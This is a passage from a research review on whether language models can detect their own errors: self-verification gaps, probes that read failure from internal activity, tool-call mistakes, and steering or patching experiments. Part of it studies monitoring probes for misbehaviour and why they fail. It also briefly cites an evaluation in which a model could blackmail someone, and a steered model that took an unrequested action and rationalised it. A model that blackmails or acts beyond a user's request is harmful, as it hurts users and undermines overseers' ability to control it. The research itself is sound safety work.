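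*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the generator and the verifier tend to make the same mistakes, so the verifier's approval adds little information. Fleming and Daw describe the same problem for an evaluation that shares its noise with the original choice. Shared mistakes could explain why models overlook most of the errors they make naturally, but not why a model corrects a sentence in the user's message and leaves the identical sentence alone in its own reply.

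### When checking adds little

Other experiments have found that models judge their own answers poorly even when no error has been inserted. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave two commercial models 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini got at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but when it had to choose one of its eight answers, it chose a right one on only 41.9%.

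Jain reports that checking still gave the model 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a single attempt would have succeeded on about 35% of the problems. The gap as Song and colleagues define it was therefore positive, but much smaller than it would have been with a perfect verifier. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement. A stronger model from another company raised the score by 3.5 points when it did the choosing, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These changes are weak evidence because they amount to only three and two problems out of 86, although *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) also finds that the checker has to be stronger than the solver.

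How a model chooses among its answers also matters. *V_1* (2026) had a model compare its answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Pairwise comparison improved faster than separate scoring, and it reached 93.3% on the 2025 AIME problems when combined with a method that merges several attempts.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. It measured how much more often an answer was right if a checker had accepted it. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to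 produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them.

A model that judges well can still show a small gap if it has already corrected the errors it can recognise while answering, because a second check then has little left to find. This may be true of the newer models that Lu and colleagues tested. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A phrase count can't confirm that the newer models corrected their errors, since a model may write "let me check" without changing anything.

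*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a 2026 pilot study, tested whether a language model could recognise valid reasoning better than it could produce it. The researchers expected that it could, and they set the criteria for judging the result in advance. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without instruction training, and 51 AIME problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The results met none of these criteria, and the researchers cancelled a planned experiment with a larger model.

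They then extended the claim to models of up to 72 billion parameters by comparing the probability each model assigned to a given final answer after valid reasoning and after corrupted reasoning. The difference was close to zero in every case, and they took this as a general limit on such models. But a reviewer noticed that the corrupted reasoning still contained the same final answer, so a model could repeat it without following the steps.

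Follow-up tests without this flaw partly reversed the conclusion. The models responded to the content of the reasoning, and those trained to follow instructions distinguished valid from corrupted reasoning five times as well when asked for a yes-or-no answer. On every problem, the small model also assigned a lower probability to the text where the researchers had altered it. It may have detected an error or only unusual wording, the same ambiguity as with OthelloGPT's illegal moves. Either way, this information did not help the model in the original test, so that result still counts as a failure.

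### What decides whether checking helps

Checking helps most when it is easier than producing the answer. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, models gained more from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about facts or specialised science. A model can check a completed Sudoku row by row, but to check a fact, it needs the same knowledge it needed to answer. Song and colleagues had already found that models improved on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

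This seems to contradict the large gap on facts that Davidson and colleagues found. One reason for the difference is how much training text covered the facts, since the gap exists only while a model has been trained on enough text to recognise a fact but too little to recall it reliably. Another is that Davidson and colleagues showed the models false versions that someone else had made, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model's own wrong answer is usually one that it rates as plausible, so it is harder to reject than a random alternative.

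Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this effect directly. Six open models that can process images answered questions about medical scans and then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. Its odds of accepting them were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 78 to 93% of its own.

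Overall, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Even when they answered the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. With medical images, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, because the checker has to find the same detail that the first attempt missed.

An error can therefore be a model's own in two senses. It can appear in the model's reply, as in Tsui's test, or it can come from the way the model solves the problem, as with the medical images. Presenting the error as someone else's helps only with the first. This may also partly explain why models in Tsui's study caught so few of their natural errors after he moved those errors to the user's message.

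Strong models are not always worst at judging their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests models on checking the steps of difficult mathematical solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both found errors least reliably in Gemini's solutions.

A review can make results worse when a model already has most answers right. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right, and a review corrects two of the five wrong ones but spoils five of the right ones. Accuracy falls to 92%, even though the model was far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Recent models still vary in how many answers they correct for each one they spoil. *SIRIS* (2026) introduced errors into simulations, asked models whether the recommendations based on them still held, and then let the models review their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and spoiled 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15.

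Differences in how hard the errors are to fix and in how answers are formatted can also distort such comparisons. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected a share of their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as a stronger model did, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that most of the apparent effect of self-correction in small and medium-sized models came from formatting changes that made the second answer easier or harder for the scoring software to read. The quality of the reasoning barely changed.

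### Judging an answer after it exists

Even a large gap is weak evidence for an outcome prediction, because a model has advantages when checking an answer that it lacked when producing it. It can read the finished answer, it gets a second run of computation, and it often faces an easier question. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that these models can't work out whether a large number is prime while computing a single token. GPT-4 therefore probably had no correct judgment to ignore when it wrote "no". In a new session, it could test the false factor it had written, which is much easier than deciding whether the number is prime.

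The false factor is a more plausible case of a model going against what it knows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model wrote it to stay consistent with its first word. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) confirms, in 22 open models, that a model's earlier answer influences its later ones. But *From Architecture to Output* (2026) shows that consistency need not mean the model knows better. Replacing an incorrect fact early in an answer reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, with no detectable difference between true and false replacements. When the researchers asked about the facts separately, the models knew almost none of them. Only 1 of 111 errors fitted the explanation that the model knew better but had already committed itself. Both results can be correct, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions whose false claims were easy to check.

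Researchers can test closer to the moment of an error by asking a model for a judgment while it is still working. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) had four small open models state their confidence as a percentage during their reasoning. These percentages were a poor guide to whether the reasoning had gone wrong. When the researchers inserted words of doubt, the models abandoned wrong lines of reasoning more often, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. A written warning can change these models' later reasoning, but they rarely produce one at the right time. Because a stated percentage is an output, the models' internal activity may have contained a warning that they did not put into words.

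## Reading predictions of failure from a model's internal activity

Probes may find warnings that never appear in a model's output, but they may also pick up signals that are easier to detect, such as that the question is hard or the topic is sensitive.

### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many examples and record its vector of activity, h, at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token of the prompt. They label each example with what they want to predict, for instance 1 if the answer turned out wrong and 0 if it was right. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

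probability of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. If h is (2, −1), w is (1, 0.5) and b is −0.5, then w · h + b is 1 and the probability is 73%. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

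Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

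A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor brake if bad actions are rare. With an AUROC of about 0.88, a probe might stop 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones. If 20 of 1,000 actions are bad, it would stop 16 bad actions and 196 good ones.

A probe can have thousands of weights, so it may fit accidents in its training examples. Researchers therefore test it on new examples, preferably from new situations, because a probe could score well on near-copies of its training examples by memorising details. Cao and colleagues, for instance, never used positions from the same Othello game for both training and testing. Another control is to shuffle the labels, which removes any real connection between activity and label. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a study of models that play tic-tac-toe, Nagar and Tan (2026) repeated each test 999 times with shuffled labels. The AUROC on new boards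 averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61 in these repeats, so luck can't explain the scores of up to 1.00 with the real labels.

Neither control shows whether the probe detects more than the obvious content of the input. Researchers can test this with a baseline that predicts failures from the prompt's text alone. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the model's activity may contain no warning of failure beyond what is evident from the prompt.

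### Illegal moves and impossible boards

Board games have exact rules, so every label is certain. Cao and colleagues read OthelloGPT's activity at layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7), where a probe could identify the contents of each square with 99.4% accuracy, about as well as in the two later layers. To study legality, they paired moves from 800 games with illegal alternatives, so the sequences in each pair differed only in the last move.

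A probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe classified moves as legal or by which of three rules they broke, with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on discs placed on occupied squares.

The researchers took these readings at the position of the move, after the network had received it as input. The probes therefore show that the network's activity registers an illegal move after it has been made, which is too late to stop it. The researchers also supplied the illegal moves. When OthelloGPT generated 1,000 games of its own, 885 contained no illegal moves. The other 115 would be a better place to look for a warning that came before the network's own error but failed to prevent it.

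Nagar and Tan trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding them for good moves. They then showed the models boards that no real game can reach. A board with five Xs and one O, for example, would be impossible. Probes separated the impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models proposed ordinary moves on both.

Nagar and Tan present this apparent knowing–doing gap only as an illustration. The probes may have relied partly on the number of Xs and Os, which anyone can count in the prompt. The models had also never learned to object to a board, so there was no reason to expect them to. And the probes gave information about the board, not about whether a particular move would fail.

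Information closer to an outcome was much harder to read. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block or can force a win, reached an AUROC of only 0.69 in the best model. Training did not raise this score, even though the model learned to choose the best move on about 74% of boards. The model may have computed the strategic situation later, while generating its reasoning, so probes on the last token of the prompt could not detect it.

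### Forecasting behaviour from the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, also read a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, and found that it often predicts what the model will do much later. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation before answering each question. A probe on the 18th of its 32 layers predicted which answer the model would give.

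Ashok and May used separate examples to set a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right. When the probe's confidence exceeded this threshold, they used its prediction as the answer and skipped the explanation. Across 27 sets of questions, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. On question sets that the probe had not seen in training, computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average.

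Other probes predicted whether the model would refuse. In one test, where the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, the probe made confident predictions for 83% of the requests. For questions that may have no answer, it made them for 44% of one set and only 15% of another. Its confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time. A probe could also predict whether the model would break a required output format, although it often made no prediction.

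Ashok and May could predict what the model was going to do from its internal activity, but when they trained probes to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, the results were close to chance. They suggest that a probe can't find knowledge that the model lacks. A brake on harmful actions would have to predict whether an action will turn out badly, which these probes failed to do.

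A single reading taken at the prompt may also be too early. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* describes a probe that takes a new reading at every token of a model's reasoning. The sequence of these readings predicted the model's later behaviour better than any single reading did. However, waiting for several readings leaves less time to act on the prediction.

### Choosing a tool and needing one

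An agent that picks the wrong tool may send an email when it should have scheduled a meeting. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such errors before the model writes its tool call. They averaged the model's activity over a few example requests for each tool, then measured how closely its activity on a new request resembled each average. The margin between two tools was small if the activity resembled their averages almost equally.

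The conference abstract of this paper reports that, in two Gemma 3 models, requests with the smallest margins led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as those with the largest. This suggests that a small margin is a strong warning of a wrong call, but the revised paper shows that such ratios can rest on few errors. Three models made only 10 to 19 errors each on nearly 500 requests from BFCL, a standard test of tool use. In Gemma 3 4B, the quarter of requests with the smallest margins contained 12 errors and the quarter with the largest contained one. One more error in the largest-margin quarter would have halved the ratio.

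The margin's AUROC on this test was 0.74 to 0.79, but most of this came from how the researchers built the averages. When a tool had no other example requests, they used its description instead. Nearly all the errors occurred with lists in which at least two tools had example requests, so flagging those lists without looking at the model gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the margin's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63, while a program that compared the texts reached 0.69 to 0.79.

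A small margin also did not indicate which tool would have been right. For the 10% of calls with the smallest margins, the researchers replaced the model's chosen tool with the one closest to its activity. This corrected one of Gemma 3 4B's calls and made 19 correct ones wrong.

An agent must also decide whether to use a tool at all. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) defined the need for a tool separately for each model. They gave the model each problem ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. They tested four models, each on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search engine.

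The models either called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. Llama 3.2 3B more often made the opposite error, failing to call the calculator when needed on 39% of problems. It called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed to and 31% of those where it did not.

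These rates depend on the definition of need. A problem counts as needing a calculator even if the model solves it without one in nine runs out of ten. An unnecessary calculator call is also a much less serious error than a confident wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The probe for calls worked well across most layers and positions. The probe for need worked at many layers and positions on arithmetic but at few on the factual questions. The researchers also traced individual problems through two of the models. In most cases where the model's need for a tool didn't match its decision to call one, the probe for need was right. The failure therefore seemed to lie in turning information about need into a decision about calling. Many mismatches occurred even when this probe's confidence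 was very high.

They also found that the two probes' directions, given by their weights w, were nearly at right angles in the last layers, just before the model produces output. They take this to be why information about need does not reach the action. But in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Need and calls were barely related in Llama 3.2 3B's behaviour, so probes trained on them would probably have unrelated directions anyway, and the angle does little to explain the mismatch.

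Cheng and colleagues tested how much the probe for need could contribute by making two models call a tool exactly when the probe indicated that they should. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 42% to 9%, but never calling the calculator would have reduced them to about 14%, because this model rarely needed it. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because following the probe reduced mismatches from 38% to 15%, while never calling the calculator would have produced mismatches on the roughly 41% of problems where the model needed it.

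### Reading a finished answer

Ashok and May could not predict wrong answers from the prompt. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, had more success by reading the model's activity over both the prompt and the answer. Their system, Gnosis, is a small network of about 5 million parameters that receives the language model's last-layer activity at every position and its attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, without changing the language model.

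Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen3 1.7B's answers to competition mathematics problems, 0.87 on its trivia answers and 0.80 on its answers to academic questions, compared with 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 for a simpler probe. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds per answer, while a separate judging model with 8 billion parameters took about one to two and a half seconds and was less accurate on the mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gnosis on the trivia answers, scoring 0.90, and on mathematics answers from a 20-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.92 and Gnosis scored 0.85.

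Gnosis is a verifier because it normally scores a complete answer, so an agent would have to wait for the score before acting. Ghasemabadi and Niu report that it also works on unfinished answers, so it might be used to stop a failing attempt early.

The contrast with Ashok and May's result suggests that information about failure builds up while the model answers. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Gnosis is more powerful than a linear probe, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

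### Reading the situation instead of the action

A probe may predict an action only because it recognises a situation where that action is common. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three ways of monitoring models for misbehaviour and found this kind of weakness in all of them.

Researchers took a direction in internal activity that perfectly distinguished a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model (AUROC 1.000). It did not flag any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or any of 342 cases where the researchers had supplied the start of an unsafe text and the model continued it. The direction captured the difference between the two models but evidently did not predict unsafe acts.

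Their test on Llama 3.1 8B is closer to the studies above. Probes applied at the end of a supplied unsafe beginning identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next scored 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common behaviour. When the researchers trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of six combinations. A probe could score well above 0.5 by recognising subject areas where the model misbehaves more often, and it would then fail in this way on a different subject.

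The remaining test used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B while the model was in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's activity was indistinguishable until the texts diverged. This follows from how such models process text, and it limits any forecast, because a probe can't reflect information that the model has not yet received.

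These three negative results concern particular methods and don't rule out a better probe. A probe that responds to the situation isn't necessarily flawed, because before the model has written anything, its activity can reflect only the prompt. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt also determines the whole output. A useful probe would rely on the features of the situation that determine whether the action is safe, so its reading would change when a small difference, such as cooler water in the spa example, changes whether the action is safe.

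The Othello probes meet this standard best. All earlier moves were the same within each comparison, so the probe could succeed only by responding to the last move. Cao and colleagues also compared pairs of legal moves, and the probe's AUROC was 0.49, close to chance, as it should be when both moves are legal. Their probes avoid the objection only because they read the move after it was made. The tic-tac-toe probes have the opposite weakness. They read the board before any move, so their perfect score concerns the board alone.

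Ashok and May's forecasts are more open to this objection. To predict that a model will refuse malicious requests, a probe may only need to recognise malice in the prompt. Predicting the answer to a multiple-choice question takes more than recognising a topic, but the probe may have partly detected which option was correct, since it tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong. The success on unseen question sets is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the probe merely learned the peculiarities of one set.

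Cheng and colleagues note that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in its text. A probe could predict that a model needs a calculator by detecting long numbers, even if the model doesn't represent its own chance of failure. The weaker results on factual questions fit this explanation, because the difficulty of those questions is hard to judge from their wording. So in the mismatches, the model may only be registering a long multiplication and answering anyway, without knowing that its answer will be wrong.

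Gnosis could also use the difficulty of a question to predict errors, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove this advantage. Gnosis may also detect signs of error that do not depend on which model wrote the answer. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 when judging mathematics answers from a related 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model.

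Wu and colleagues tested the objection most directly. They used MetaTool, another test set, in which every request comes with ten similar tools. The three models chose the wrong tool on 25 to 29% of 995 requests. The researchers compared the internal margin with a margin based only on the text of the request and the tool descriptions. The internal margin scored 0.75, 0.53 and 0.80 when read at the end of the prompt, as planned, while the text baseline scored 0.73, 0.73 and 0.74. The internal margin scored 0.80, 0.83 and 0.77 when read in a middle layer at the point where the answer begins, clearly beating the text baseline in two of the three models. With this second reading, holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest margins would have caught 55 to 62% of the errors, but would also have held back 121 to 159 correct calls. The researchers chose this layer and position after seeing the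 results.

The researchers also reordered the list of tools without changing the tools or the request, which sometimes changed the model's choice. A probe that detected only the meaning of the request would match the choice made under either order equally often. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe's reading matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times, so it reflected something about the coming action. In Qwen 3 4B, both counts were 76. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were 92 and 80, too small a difference to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

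## Changing internal activity to test whether the prediction is used

A probe can read a signal accurately even if the network doesn't use it, and it can miss activity that affects the network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found examples of both in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately at the positions that show the objects, but replacing the activity there did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at such positions did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from it.

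A trained probe picks up any pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not later layers respond to it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depended on that information.

### What steering, patching and ablation test

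As an equation, steering is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original vector, v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Esakkiraja and colleagues found v by contrasting cases where a model called a tool with cases where it did not, so a positive α should make a call more likely and a negative one less likely. A large push in any direction may change the output, so researchers usually compare the result with that of a push of the same size in a random direction.

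A patch might push the model towards the desired answer in every situation. A patched booking agent, for example, might cancel safe bookings as well as unsafe ones. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) checks for this by copying activity from a prompt that spells out a constraint into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one where it has been removed. The patch counts as a repair only if it multiplies the odds of the right answer over a tempting shortcut by more than 2.7 when the constraint applies, and changes them by a smaller factor when it has been removed.

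Ablation removes a signal, usually by setting the activity to zero or to its average over many runs. It tests whether the signal is necessary for the output, whereas steering and patching test whether the signal is enough to change it. The results can differ when two positions carry the same warning, since removing only one may have no effect.

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention may damage something other than its target. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct medical answers that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong during long reasoning. Probes could detect the failures, but 29 versions of steering left accuracy almost unchanged. The same code did steer refusals, so a programming error is unlikely. Erasing the signal the probes detected lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but 88% of that signal overlapped with directions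 the model used for the task itself, so the drop does not show that the model used it as a warning.

Patched activity may also not fit the rest of the computation. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers blended activity from correct solutions into wrong ones. With an equal blend, the accuracy of the smaller of two models fell to 0%. The researchers conclude that the error signal does not influence the answer, but a patch that breaks the model can't settle this. Their revision test is more informative about a brake. When they asked the model to revise only its wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Even perfect error detection would have done little to repair these answers, though it could still have stopped the model from giving them.

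If steering has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may use it in a different form from the one the probe found. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models of several sizes through training and found a result consistent with either explanation. Probes could read the target information from the earliest stage, but steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect, and early in training it occasionally moved behaviour the wrong way.

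### Illegal chess moves that the board rules out

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 small models trained to continue chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. The models then played against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Starting from 1,000 different openings, one model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this program.

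A probe on the last layer read which piece, if any, stood on each of the 64 squares. The models sometimes played illegal moves in games against an opponent that tried to make this reading as wrong as possible. For the models trained on the most data, 81 to 98% of these moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the reading was more accurate than the model's choice of move. For the models trained on the least data, the figure was only 42 to 74%.

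If the models chose their moves from this board, an opponent that spoiled the reading should have caused many illegal moves. But that opponent caused an illegal move in only 54% of games against the model in the example above, while an opponent that moved at random caused one in 67%. Training the models to report the board as a second task also barely helped. The strongest opponent still caused an illegal move in 97.6% of games against the same type of model with this extra training.

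These results are limited because the probe reads activity after the last layer, where it is too late to work out which moves the board allows. A model might use the board in earlier layers and merely carry a copy to the end. Balogh and Jelasity themselves cite Othello studies which argue that the board does influence a network's moves. They also report that the changes in activity that would improve the board reading are nearly at right angles to those that would improve the move. But unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles when each vector has 768 numbers, as with the two probes of Cheng and colleagues.

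The probed board also has to be combined with the rules of chess to give a prediction about a move. Balogh and Jelasity applied those rules themselves to find out whether a move was illegal, and the models may never have done so.

### Impossible questions that models answer anyway

Language models often answer impossible questions. For instance, they may answer 0 when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or True when asked for the value of the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which produces an error. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) examined 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in the activity before the first word of the answer separated impossible questions from similar possible ones, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The same method separated hard questions from easy ones much less well, so the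 direction did not just reflect difficulty.

Du and Hu compared this direction with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles, averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85°. They conclude that the models recognise impossibility but that this information does not reach the mechanism for declining.

The two directions need not match, because an undefined cotangent is a different kind of problem from a request for help with a crime. A more relevant comparison is with another direction Du and Hu found, which distinguished impossible questions where a model pointed out the problem from those it simply answered. The average cosine between the warning and this direction was 0.40, an angle of about 66°, so the warning partly overlaps with whatever leads a model to object.

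Steering showed that the warning can affect the answer. Du and Hu added the direction while a model answered possible questions and subtracted it on impossible questions where the model had noticed the problem. In Mistral 7B, this changed the model's response 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a random direction did. Across maths and code questions in four models, 10 of 16 tests showed an effect of at least 30 points. In most of the others, strong steering often produced garbled text, which can be mistaken for success. On factual questions, the apparent effect in Mistral 7B fell from 34 points to 4 when the researchers stopped counting garbled answers.

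These results partly conflict with the idea that the signal cannot affect the output. The models could respond to a stronger version of it, so the natural signal may have been too weak. The subtraction results suggest that models rely on the signal when they object, although subtracting a large amount may do more than remove the signal. The main experiment did not test adding the direction on impossible questions that a model had answered, which would most directly show whether a stronger signal prevents the error. A coarser test of 16 models did measure whether steering reduced such answers, and steering worked least well on factual questions.

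A warning can also reach the output and be outweighed there. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed logically. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. Probes distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, and with a score of 0.90 when the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words.

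Most of this information was still present at the last step. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but a constant preference for "yes" kept this from showing in its answers. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 6 points for a valid conclusion and by 4 for an invalid one. The model would always answer "yes", but subtracting 5 points from the "yes" score would make it right in both cases. In the model tested, the preference was 4.6 times as large as the standard deviation of the difference. Across 90 combinations of models and answer labels, accuracy depended closely on the size of this preference.

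Unanswerable questions show a less extreme version of this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) calculates a margin at the end of the prompt that is positive when a model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched the model's subsequent behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions lowered the margin, but it stayed above zero for an average of 27% of them, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. This is consistent with a warning that influences the decision but is often too weak to reverse it, though the evidence is only correlational.

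### Decisions that form before the reasoning ends

Even a strong warning may come too late if the model has already settled on an action. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two tests of tool use. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both tests. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

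Some of this success may come from detecting the situation rather than the decision, because some requests in one of the tests offered no tools. A probe can also pick up something more immediate than the final decision, such as the candidate answer that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which studies final answers, checks for this by training a second probe at the same position to read that candidate.

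Steering changed many of the decisions. On one test, the strongest push made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it otherwise would not have, and prevented 49% of its usual calls. With the same push, the figures for GLM-Z1-9B were only 21% and 11%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task did not change any decisions.

After such a change, the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only adjust the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, decided that this must be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100. Reasoning did not protect the model against steering. When the model answered without reasoning, steering triggered tool calls in only 29%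 of cases.

These experiments do not show that the early decision determined the outcome. The researchers calculated the direction from activity before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have had its effect at any point. The signal also predicts only the model's choice and contains no information about whether the call will work. For a brake, the result mainly suggests that a warning arising during the reasoning may have to overcome an existing inclination, and that the reasoning may justify the action instead of checking it.

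The model settled on a move more gradually in the grid of cells studied by Okcu and colleagues. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. Where the researchers could identify a sentence that stated the choice, the model's preference had usually settled about 500 tokens before that sentence.

Changing the text strongly affected the preferred move. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time, while a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

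Changing the activity was much less effective. The researchers edited the activity at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Steering produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction, and replacing all of the activity at these tokens with a copy from another run did so in 20.8% at best. One likely reason is that the model could still use the unedited activity at earlier positions. In addition, the researchers could read well from these tokens how decided the model was, which is different from which move it favoured. They caution that the failed edits do not show that the model does not use the information.

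Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so a better description of the grid would not have prevented those 66 switches.

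### An error signal that the model uses

Kumaran and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a signal about errors affects what a model does next. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and then let the model answer again.

The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, about 24 were wrong, and the model flagged eight of these along with one or two right ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. About a third of these changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model had always chosen the most probable token, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

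The probability of the original answer did not predict which errors the model would flag. Among wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.48, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.74 and a probe of the model's activity at the line break right after the answer scored 0.96. This fits a second-order signal, meaning an evaluation different from the one that selected the answer. The line break comes before the question about correctness, so the question cannot have triggered the evaluation.

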